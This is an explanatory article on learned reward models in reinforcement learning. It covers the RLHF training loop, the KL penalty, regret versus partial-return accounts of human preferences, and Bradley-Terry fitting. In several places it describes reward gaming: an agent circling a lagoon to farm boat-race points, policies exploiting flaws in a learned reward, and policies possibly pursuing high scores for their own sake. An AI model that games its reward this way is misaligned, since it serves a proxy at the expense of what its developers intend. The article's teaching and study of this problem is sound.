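# Learned reward models in reinforcement learning: what they approximate, how they are trained and where they fail

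## What is a learned reward model, and why not write the reward by hand?

A learned reward model, or reward network, is a neural network that takes a piece of behaviour as input and returns a number for how good that behaviour is. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule that assigns the reward, or the task already has one, such as the score in a video game. A reward model replaces that rule. Engineers fit its parameters, $\theta$, to data about what people want, usually comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two behaviours, or demonstrations, in which a person shows the behaviour wanted. The fitted network, $r_\theta$, then supplies the reward during training. DeepMind (2017) called it a "reward predictor". Early work applied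 the method to simulated robots and Atari games, but it became famous through ChatGPT, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as a standard part of training language models.

### The vocabulary, with a robot and a door

A robot stands in a corridor, three steps from a door it must reach. The *state* is the robot's current situation, here its distance from the door. An *action* is something the robot can do next, here step forward, step back or stand still. The *transition* rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. On a slippery floor, a forward step might fail one time in ten. The *policy* is the rule that chooses actions, usually by assigning each one a probability. Running the policy produces a *trajectory*, which is a sequence of states and actions. A *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory.

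The *reward function* gives a number to each action in each state. The simplest one for this task pays 1 for the step that reaches the door and 0 for everything else. The *return* of a trajectory $\tau$ is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as

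$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h),$$

where $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, and $H$ is the number of steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that walks straight to the door earns $0 + 0 + 0.81$. One that stands still for two steps first earns 0.66. Discounting has turned "reach the door" into "reach the door soon".

Training algorithms use two more quantities to determine which actions to encourage. The *value function* $V_\pi(s)$ is the average return that policy $\pi$ earns from state $s$ onwards. The *action value* $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same average when the robot takes action $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards. Their difference, $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Suppose the robot is one pace from the door, the floor is dry, and the policy steps forward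 half the time and stands still the other half. The value of that state is 0.91. The action value is 1 for stepping forward and 0.82 for standing still, so the advantages are +0.09 and −0.09. Policy gradient methods, a large family of algorithms, make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely.

Return, value and advantage are all defined in terms of the reward function, and their definitions don't include what the engineer intended. If the reward function is wrong, they are wrong too, and the algorithm optimises them just as efficiently.

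### Why the reward is hard to write

The reward given only at the door is correct but hard to learn from. In a large building, a robot that starts by moving at random may never reach the door, and then every trajectory earns zero. An engineer might therefore add 1 point for every step that brings the robot closer, but this makes pacing back and forth more rewarding than reaching the door. A robot that walks straight to the door in three steps earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$ before the episode ends, while a robot that keeps stepping forward and back forever earns about 5.26. Even a bonus of 3 points for arriving would leave the pacing robot ahead.

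OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes this happening with an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

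The corridor reward is easy to fix by subtracting a point for each backward step, after which pacing earns only about 0.53. But this fix depends on someone noticing the fault and being able to express the goal in quantities the program can measure, such as distance to a door. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what that function should be.

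A backflip is easier to recognise than to specify as a reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) prints the reward that its researchers wrote by hand for a simulated one-legged robot. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by the sum of 1, 0.3 times the height, 0.1 times a term that combines motor commands with velocities, and 0.05 times the backward slide. Writing it took two hours. The robot did flip, but less elegantly than one trained on about 900 human judgements, which took an evaluator less than an hour. The example shows that a person can supply a usable goal without knowing which coefficients belong in the formula. It does not prove that learned rewards are better in general, because it covers a single task and elegance is a matter of opinion.

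Text is harder still, because no sensor readings correspond to a good summary. Researchers long used automatic scores such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE gives a high score to "the minister did resign" when the reference is "the minister did not resign". *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was motivated by language tasks for which programmed rewards are poor proxies for the real goal. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes another difficulty, using the example of driving. A driver balances many aims at once, and even someone who can list them all may not be able to say exactly how much each should count.

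The main reason not to have a person give the rewards directly is cost. Deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues judged it prohibitively expensive to have a human score all of it. People also find it hard to give consistent numerical scores. A reward model gets round both problems because people judge a small sample and a network extends their judgements to everything else. In the 2017 experiments, human feedback covered less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions, so the reward for the rest depended on the network's extrapolation.

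### The reward-learning loop

Most systems follow the same cycle, whatever the task.

1. **Collect judgements or examples.** The current policy produces behaviour, and people compare pieces of it. For the corridor robot, a person might watch two short clips and pick the one that looks more like going to the door. With demonstrations, a person steers the robot to the door and the system records the path.
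2. **Fit $r_\theta$.** An ordinary supervised learning procedure adjusts $\theta$ until the network tends to give higher scores to the behaviour that people preferred, or until the demonstrated behaviour scores well against the alternatives.
3. **Train the policy on $r_\theta$.** A reinforcement learning algorithm runs as usual, except that each reward comes from the network. Nobody needs to watch.
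4. **Collect fresh data.** The improved policy does things that the old one never did. People judge some of this new behaviour, and the cycle returns to the fitting of $r_\theta$.

Some systems leave out the fourth step. The argument for keeping it is that the reward model is otherwise trained only on the behaviour of earlier policies. A model fitted to clips of a robot stumbling near its starting point has no data on what happens at the door. As the policy reaches situations outside that data, the model's scores become unreliable, and training shifts the policy towards behaviour that is scored too highly. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback throughout training improved performance and stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

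How much fresh data matters seems to depend on the task. Ziegler and colleagues trained some language models using comparisons gathered only from the original model, and others using new comparisons gathered throughout training, with the reward model refitted 19 times. On summaries of online posts, human labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh data 71 percent of the time, and the other policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. The two did about equally well when the task was only to continue a text in a cheerful or descriptive style. One possible reason is that the style tasks needed very little data.

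Christiano and colleagues trained the policy, collected human comparisons and fitted the reward network in parallel, with each process passing its results to the next. The reward therefore changed while the policy was learning from it, so they chose algorithms that tolerate such changes. Repetition is still part of the method. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, describes reward model training as a process that developers can repeat with the updated language model and new human feedback.

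### A language model's response as a single action

The vocabulary carries over to language models with some changes. The policy is the language model, and the state is the prompt, the text to which the model responds. As Lambert explains, the usual setup treats the whole response as one action, although the model generates it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each token could be treated as a separate action. The reward model scores the response once, when it is complete. There is no transition, because the next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the response. Researchers call this kind of one-step problem a bandit.

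Implementations also usually drop discounting by setting $\gamma = 1$, so the final score counts equally for every token that led up to it. Value and advantage become simpler too. The value of a prompt is the average score of the policy's responses to it, and the advantage of a response is how far its score lies above or below that average.

A person who compares two answers judges each as a whole, so a single score at the end suits the data. But one score carries little information. If a 400-word response contains one false sentence, the low score does not show where the fault lies, and the algorithm has to infer it from many other responses. Treating the task as a single step is also a convention. Developers can model a long conversation as a problem with many steps, and then transitions matter again.

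### The usual objective and its KL penalty

The corridor robot starts from a random policy, so there is nothing in its early behaviour worth preserving. A language model starts from a great deal of earlier training, and optimising a reward model can destroy what that training achieved. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and train the new policy $\pi$ to maximise

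$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r_\theta(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \,\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and $y$ is a response. The first term is the average score the reward model gives the policy's responses, and it pushes the policy towards responses that $r_\theta$ scores highly. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly.

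The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. People often call it a distance, but strictly it isn't one, because swapping $P$ and $Q$ can change its value. To estimate it, a program samples a response from the new policy, computes the response's log-probability under both models, and subtracts the reference model's value from the new policy's. The reward for each response is then $r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, the form that Ziegler and colleagues used.

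The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the optimal policy moves from the reference policy toward responses that the reward model scores highly. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r_\theta/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. It gives the better-scored response a probability of 0.62 when $\beta = 2$, 0.73 when $\beta = 1$, and above 0.9999 when $\beta = 0.1$.

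Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep some variety in the responses and to hold the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are still valid. The penalty also helped define their style tasks, because they asked people to judge only the style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They expected a policy trained on a score for positive sentiment without the penalty to write incoherent text. Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence at a chosen level.

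However, the KL penalty measures only how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, not whether the move was an improvement. Suppose the reference policy would produce a certain string of nonsense once in a million responses, and the new policy produces it half the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for that response is about 1.3 points. That outweighs the error if the reward model overrates the string by 1 point, but not if it overrates it by 5. An excellent answer that was just as rare under the reference policy and became just as common would receive the same penalty. Even so, Lambert reports that most implementations still used the KL penalty as of 2026.

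### Where the idea came from

The idea of inferring a reward from behaviour goes back to Russell's 1998 *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first methods for doing this, using observations of optimal behaviour. A separate line of work started from human judgements. In TAMER (2009), people scored an agent's actions as it learned. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011. These early systems handled small problems, often with features that researchers had chosen by hand. Deep networks largely removed these limits for learning from demonstrations in 2016 and, in work by Christiano and colleagues, for learning from comparisons in 2017. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019, using a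 version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* then used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, and ChatGPT followed in 2022. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) see the main risk in the move from control to language, because the optimisation methods came from fields where success is clearly defined, while most of what people want from a text is not. Developers of language models have since added rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right, alongside learned rewards.

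## What does the network approximate, and how does that differ from the environment's reward?

Researchers describe the output of $r_\theta$ in at least four ways. It may estimate the environment's hidden reward, the utility behind people's choices, the probabilities of those choices, or how good each action is compared with the best one available. The training procedure can be identical in all four cases, but the interpretations differ in what the evidence supports and, for the last one, in what happens when an algorithm maximises the output.

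### A hidden score, a utility or a prediction of choices

A learned reward can be tested on a benchmark where the true reward is known. Christiano and colleagues did this with Atari games and simulated robots, hiding the true reward from the agent. They blacked out the score on the screen, and they removed the rule that ended an episode when a robot fell over, because an abrupt ending would have given the agent information about the task. Then they used the hidden reward to evaluate the trained policies. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots nearly matched robots trained on the true reward. Atari was harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent improved on most of the games but never got past the first level of Qbert.

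A good result on this test means that maximising $r_\theta$ led to behaviour that the hidden reward also favours. The two functions may still give different numbers, and some of the results suggest that they do. In one experiment, a program supplied 1,400 comparisons, always preferring the clip with more true reward. Robots trained on these comparisons did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the learned function gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a reward. Something similar happened with human labels in the racing game Enduro, where an agent that starts by acting randomly rarely overtakes anyone. People rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and their agent beat the one trained on the score. An exact copy of the score could not have helped in this way. To show that $r_\theta$ matches the hidden reward, researchers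 have to compare the two functions directly, as *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) did when it examined the fit of its reward model.

Outside benchmarks there is usually no hidden score, so Christiano and colleagues treat $r_\theta$ as a "latent factor" that explains people's judgements. They use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each behaviour has an unobserved utility and that people pick the better of two behaviours more reliably as the gap in utility grows. If such a network predicts choices well, then one number per behaviour summarises those choices well, but this doesn't show that people have such a utility or that the network has learned it. For example, if the more thorough answer in a dataset is always the longer one, a labeller who values thoroughness and a labeller who just likes length would produce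 the same data.

The most cautious reading is that $r_\theta$ only predicts choices. Lambert interprets the scores of language reward models this way. A 1-point gap between two answers predicts that a labeller will prefer the higher-scored one about 73 percent of the time, and a 2-point gap predicts 88 percent. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) limits the prediction further, to the raters who produced the data. These predictions are easy to test on held-out comparisons. Researchers check how often the network picks the winner, and whether it is right 73 percent of the time when it predicts 73 percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends running such tests and examining the behaviour that the reward model leads to, rather than reading the raw score as an absolute utility. It also notes that a good result may mean little, because if every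 rejected answer in the data is obviously bad, the network may learn about format or refusals but nothing about subtle falsehoods.

### Do people judge the reward or the decision?

All three readings leave open what people attend to when they compare two clips. The standard assumption is that they add up the reward inside each clip, a sum called the *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed instead that people judge *regret*, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

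$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the value and action value under the best policy, and $A^* = Q^* - V^*$ is the *optimal advantage*, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for every worse one. In a deterministic task, regret simplifies to the value of the clip's first state minus the sum of the reward in the clip and the value of its last state.

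The partial-return and regret accounts can predict opposite choices. Knox and colleagues imagine two clips of a car near a brick wall. In clip A, the car starts in a safe position and drives fast at the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In clip B, the car starts on course for a crash and swerves away with only a scrape. If a crash scores −100, a scrape −5 and everything else 0, clip A has a partial return of 0 and clip B has −5, so the partial-return account predicts that people choose A more than 99 percent of the time. Clip A has a regret of 100, because the car could have finished with 0 and is about to finish with −100. Clip B has a regret of 0, because the driver did the best thing available, so the regret account predicts that people almost always choose B.

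The partial return and regret accounts also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high partial return, but it also has positive regret because it was still a poor decision.

Knox and colleagues tested both accounts, partial return and regret, on 1,812 choices by 50 people. The participants learned the rules and rewards of a game in which a van makes a delivery on a grid, then compared short clips of the van. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the clip that improved the van's prospects more. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 percent for the choices people actually made. Regret predicted the choices better than partial return but left most of the variation in this dataset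 unexplained. With between about 18 and 90 choices to learn from, rewards fitted under the regret account produced near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more, rewards fitted under either account always did.

The way researchers ask for preferences also affects what people attend to. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, displayed either the partial return or the regret of each clip. People's choices moved towards the displayed quantity, although nobody told them to use it. Teaching people to calculate one of the two quantities also influenced their choices, at least within the same game. In a new game, the training in partial return carried over but the training in regret did not, possibly because regret is more tiring to calculate. Christiano and colleagues had told their contractors to judge only events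 they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent had reached that situation. Such instructions push people towards partial return, so a result about one labelling interface may not hold for another.

A more basic objection is that labellers may not know what the best behaviour is. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure, and therefore prefers a clip in which the robot heads left. A learning algorithm that uses the real map, and is designed on the assumption that the person knows it, will infer that the person wants the robot on the left. Marklund and Van Roy add the person's own estimate of what comes next, right or wrong, to the partial return. They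 fit that estimate separately from the reward, which keeps mistaken beliefs out of the inferred goal. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) also doesn't require labellers to know the best behaviour, but they need a roughly correct idea of how the policy they are watching would continue.

These proposals differ on whose future people imagine, but in each, people consider what would happen after the clip ends, and that alone changes what the network learns.

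### Why the fitted function becomes an advantage

The training procedure looks for a function $g$ whose sums over clips explain the choices:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \operatorname{logistic}\Big(\sum_t g(s^1_t,a^1_t) - \sum_t g(s^2_t,a^2_t)\Big).$$

Training makes $g$ approximate the function that generated the data. That function is the reward if people choose by partial return, and the optimal advantage $A^*$ if they choose by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) argues that many systems described as learning a reward have been learning an advantage.

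Suppose the corridor robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the door, with no discounting. The environment then gives the same reward for every action, while the optimal advantage ranks the actions. The last column adds 1.5 to each advantage, for a reason explained below.

| Action | Environment reward | Optimal advantage | Advantage plus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
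| Stand still | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Step back | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |

An algorithm that uses the exact advantage as its reward still finds the right policy. The best action in every state earns 0 and nothing earns more, so whatever the discount factor, the best possible return is 0, and a robot achieves it only by taking the best action every time. The advantage is even easier to learn from than the original reward, because it immediately shows whether each action was a mistake. Replacing the reward with the advantage is an example of *potential shaping*, which uses a function of the state to change the reward without changing the best policies.

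The network only approximates the advantage, and comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine its zero point. If the network adds 1.5 to every step, each three-step clip gains 4.5 points and every predicted choice stays the same. However, the shifted values in the last column of the table work badly as a reward. Without discounting, the best policy is never to reach the door, because a robot that stands still collects half a point per step forever, while a robot that reaches the door stops collecting reward.

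Knox and colleagues trace the problem to loops, stretches of behaviour that end in the state where they began. If any loop has a positive total score, the agent can repeat it forever and will avoid finishing. If every loop has a negative total score, the agent will finish as soon as it can, which is just as bad in a task it is supposed to keep doing. Discounting weakens both effects. Skipping reinforcement learning and taking the highest-scoring action avoids them entirely, because adding 1.5 to every action's score doesn't change which action scores highest. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) takes this idea further and learns a policy directly from regret-based choices, without a reward network.

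Knox and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for anyone who does want to use the function as a reward, which is to let clips continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. A three-step clip in which the robot arrives after one step then contains one scored step and two zeros, so a constant added to the scored steps no longer cancels. In 30 small grid worlds, this moved the best score in each state closer to zero, but not all the way, and greatly improved the policies trained on the learned function.

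The paper's other experiments show when using the learned function as a reward does harm. In 90 grid worlds, this did no harm when the function was shifted so that the best action in every state scored exactly 0. Without that shift, it occasionally did harm. A preprint of the paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), reports 1,080 runs, of which only 75 showed any difference between maximising the function as a reward and taking the highest-scoring action. The loop totals correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of those runs, and both methods were close to optimal in the other two. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from the approximate advantage than from the true reward, although taking the highest-scoring action did better still. In all these experiments a program generated the choices by regret, so the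 results show what follows if people judge by regret. The evidence that people do so comes mainly from the delivery game.

Knox and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of why reward learning has worked so well despite a doubtful assumption. The explanation has limits, because a reward learned from people who look ahead is not always an advantage. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) consider people who choose by reward plus expected future reward, and a learned function that can score only states. If each comparison is between two moves from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states, the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant. Unlike an advantage, this reward does not subtract the value of the state the agent leaves, so an agent can stay in a promising state and collect its value repeatedly.

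In Marklund and colleagues' example, an agent must pass through a stepping stone with a reward of −1 to reach a goal with a large reward, and then wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose the goal gives 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps, so that a full cycle earns about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward mistakenly gives 1 for being on the stepping stone, the agent maximizes it by staying there, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest of any policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect when the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. Their proof covers only this small example, but they note that the rewards Ibarz and colleagues learned for Atari were also highly shaped. The reassuring results of Knox and colleagues therefore apply to a function close to the true advantage, with its zero in nearly the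 right place, but not to every learned reward that includes some expectation of future reward.

### One answer, one step

For language models, the argument about regret has so far changed the interpretation of $r_\theta$ more than the training. The usual one-step method ignores the rest of the conversation, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0 between turns. This is hard to justify for a chatbot if $r_\theta$ is a reward, because a reply may help three messages later, but it needs no justification if $r_\theta$ is an advantage, which already includes later consequences. Knox and colleagues show that both interpretations lead to the same algorithm.

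The distinction between rewards and advantages matters when developers train on whole conversations or long tasks. Adding up rewards over many turns makes sense, but adding up approximate advantages brings back the problem with loops and endings. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the regret reading applies to text as well, because people judge an answer against better ones they can imagine. That is plausible, but the delivery game does not test it, because a participant who knows the rules can work out the van's best route, while nobody can work out the best reply to a request for advice.

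### How a learned reward differs from the environment's

The algorithm that trains the policy receives a numerical reward from either the environment or a network, but the two kinds of reward have different properties.

| | Environment reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The task defines it | A network estimates it from data |
| Where it holds | Everywhere, by definition | Near the behaviour that people judged |
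| Zero and scale | The task sets both | Only differences count |
| During training | Usually stays the same | Often changes as new judgements arrive |
| What it can depend on | Anything in the state of the world | What labellers could see and the network's inputs can represent |

An environment's reward is defined in every state, but it may not capture what the designers want. The boat-race score was exact and still rewarded going in circles. A learned reward can be closer to the designers' intention but unreliable in situations that nobody judged. Christiano and colleagues saw this in Pong when they used only comparisons from the start of training. The network captured part of the game, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played the same rally over and over.

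A language reward model's scores have no common zero across prompts. If the network adds 10 points to every answer to one question, its predictions for that question stay the same, so an answer that scores 12 there may be worse than one that scores 3 on another question. The gap between two answers' scores reflects how consistently people choose one over the other, not how much they care. Nearly everyone prefers a sentence without a spelling mistake to the same sentence with one, so this trivial fault produces a large gap. Christiano and colleagues regarded the scale as arbitrary and rescaled their rewards to suit the learning algorithm. With a KL penalty, the scale matters because doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$.

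Labellers cannot reliably teach a network to penalise something they cannot see, even if they would care about it. The original reward functions for the simulated robots included a penalty for using large forces in the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed it from the benchmark because forces do not show up in a video. The equivalent in a text might be a false citation that a labeller has no time to check.

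### Reward, forecast and goal

A reward model scores what has happened, while a value function predicts how much reward is still to come under a particular policy. The two are easy to confuse because both are often networks that output one number. In the corridor, each time step gives a reward of −1 regardless of the robot's policy, but the value of a state depends on the policy. Three steps from the door, the value is −3 for a robot that walks straight there and −6 for one that stands still half the time. In language model training, the value function predicts, after each token, the score that the finished response will get. It is trained on the outputs of $r_\theta$, so if those rewards are mistaken, it learns to predict the mistaken rewards.

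Training a policy on the scores of $r_\theta$ does not copy $r_\theta$ into the policy, so the policy's goal, if it has one, may differ from what $r_\theta$ scores highly. Suppose the door is always at the east end of the corridor during training. A perfect reward model will give identical scores to a robot that has learned to go to the door and a robot that has learned to go east, and only moving the door would tell them apart. Inspecting $r_\theta$ therefore cannot show whether a policy has learned to do the intended task, to follow a habit that happened to go with it, or to pursue high scores for their own sake.

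## How is a reward network trained from comparisons of behaviour?

Each comparison consists of two clips and a record of which one a person picked. The network must return a number for every step, even though no one has scored the clips or their steps. Most methods learn these numbers from the comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to score items from paired comparisons.

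### From step scores to a loss

The network scores each step of clip $A$, and the clip's total is the sum

$$R_\theta(A) = \sum_t r_\theta(s^A_t, a^A_t).$$

The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a positive strength and sets the chance that $A$ beats $B$ equal to $A$'s share of their combined strength. A total reward can be negative, so the strength here is its exponential:

$$P_\theta(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(A)}}{e^{R_\theta(A)} + e^{R_\theta(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_\theta(A) - R_\theta(B))}}.$$

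Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{R_\theta(A)}$ gives the form on the right, which is the logistic function of the difference between the totals. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training then looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign gives a quantity to minimise, the negative log-likelihood:

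$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \operatorname{logistic}\big(R_\theta(W_i) - R_\theta(L_i)\big).$$

Here $W_i$ is the clip the person picked in comparison $i$, and $L_i$ is the other clip. Language reward models use the same loss but replace the sum over steps with one score for the whole response.

Suppose the network gives clip $A$ a total reward of 1.2 and clip $B$ a total reward of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person picks $A$ is 0.69. The loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$ if the person picks $A$ and $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$ if the person picks $B$. Adding 5 to both totals changes neither the prediction nor the losses, because the gap is still 0.8.

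### What a single label does

Let $p$ be the predicted probability that $A$ wins, and let $y$ be 1 if the person picked $A$ and 0 if the person picked $B$. The gradient of the loss for this comparison is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = (p - y)\,\big(\nabla_\theta R_\theta(A) - \nabla_\theta R_\theta(B)\big).$$

Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which raises the score of the clip that the person picked and lowers the score of the other. The size of the update is proportional to the size of $p - y$. In the example, this is 0.31 if the person picks $A$ and 0.69 if the person picks $B$, so the surprising label changes the network more than twice as much. With a gap of 5, it is 0.007 for the expected label and 0.993 for the surprising one, about 150 times as much. Labels that confirm a confident prediction therefore have almost no effect, and most of the change comes from pairs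 that the network gets wrong. This is efficient when the labels are right, but when someone presses the wrong key on an obvious pair, the factor is close to its maximum size of 1.

The total is a sum, so a comparison changes the score of every step in a clip by the same amount. The network learns to score steps differently only from the differences between clips. Suppose the corridor robot goes forward twice and then stands still in clip $A$, and goes forward once and then stands still twice in clip $B$. If the reward depends only on the action, a vote for $A$ raises the score of "forward" twice and lowers it once, and raises the score of "stand still" once and lowers it twice. Overall, the score of going forward rises and the score of standing still falls, although nobody judged either action separately. This works only if the two clips contain the actions in different proportions.

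Repeated judgements of one pair determine the size of the gap. If three people out of four pick $A$, the loss is $-3\ln p - \ln(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 3/4$. This probability corresponds to a gap of $\ln\frac{3/4}{1/4} = \ln 3$, or about 1.10. Assmus and colleagues use the same inversion without a reward network. They first estimate the choice probability, then convert it into a difference in return. Even at the best fit, the average loss per judgement is 0.56 because the four people disagree, so a loss well above zero does not prove that the network has fitted badly.

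If all four people pick $A$, there is no best gap, since widening it always lowers the loss. In practice, the gap stays finite because training stops, other comparisons involve the same parameters, or engineers add regularisation, which penalises large parameters.

### What the model assumes about people

The Bradley-Terry model puts all behaviour on one scale. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move a piece of toast to a plate. In one video it grabs the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. If half the labellers care more about hygiene and half care more about not dropping the toast, the fitted difference in reward is zero, as it would be for two identical videos, so the network cannot represent that both groups felt strongly.

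*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response from a language model a probability distribution over quality ratings instead of one score. The distribution can have two peaks when people disagree about the response. The paper also shows where the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model comes from. The derivation assumes that a person compares responses by drawing a noisy quality score for each and picking the higher one. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a single peak, and has the same shape for every response, the choice probabilities are those of Bradley-Terry, but the curve would differ with another kind of noise.

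Gaps on a single scale also add up, which gives a testable prediction. If $A$ beats $B$ three times in four and $B$ beats $C$ three times in four, each gap is $\ln 3$, so the gap between $A$ and $C$ must be $2 \ln 3$ and $A$ should beat $C$ nine times in ten. A single scale cannot fit circular preferences. If people always prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, the lowest loss comes from giving all three the same score, which predicts a probability of one half for every comparison.

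The last assumption is that the error rate depends only on the gap. Two pairs with the same gap should have the same error rate, even if one is easy to see and the other is hidden behind the robot's arm. Real errors are more varied. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark for preference-based learning, replaces people with simulated teachers that make controlled mistakes. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) lists the teachers' behaviours as random choices that follow Bradley-Terry, short-sighted judgements, accidental mistakes, skipped questions and answers of "equal". An accidental mistake flips the label with a fixed probability, however obvious the right answer is, whereas under Bradley-Terry the chance of an error shrinks towards zero as the gap grows.

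Christiano and colleagues handled such slips by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. The predicted probability becomes

$$P' = 0.9\,P_\theta(A \succ B) + 0.05,$$

which never goes above 0.95 or below 0.05. The effect on a wrong key press is large. With a gap of 5, a label for the lower-scored clip gives a loss of 5.0 under the plain model and 2.9 with the allowance, and the push on the gap drops from 0.99 to 0.11. The network can now treat an absurd label as a slip. The price is that it also learns more slowly from a surprising label that happens to be correct.

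### Ties and unanswerable pairs

The Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to a tie. Christiano and colleagues let people answer "tie" as evidence that the clips are equally good, and counted it as half a vote for each clip, so the loss is $-\tfrac12 \ln p - \tfrac12 \ln(1-p)$. This is smallest at $p = 1/2$, so training on a tie moves the two totals closer together. At the earlier gap of 0.8, the gradient with respect to the gap has size 0.19, which is smaller than for a vote for either clip. People could also answer "can't tell", which gives no evidence about the clips, and the program then discarded the pair.

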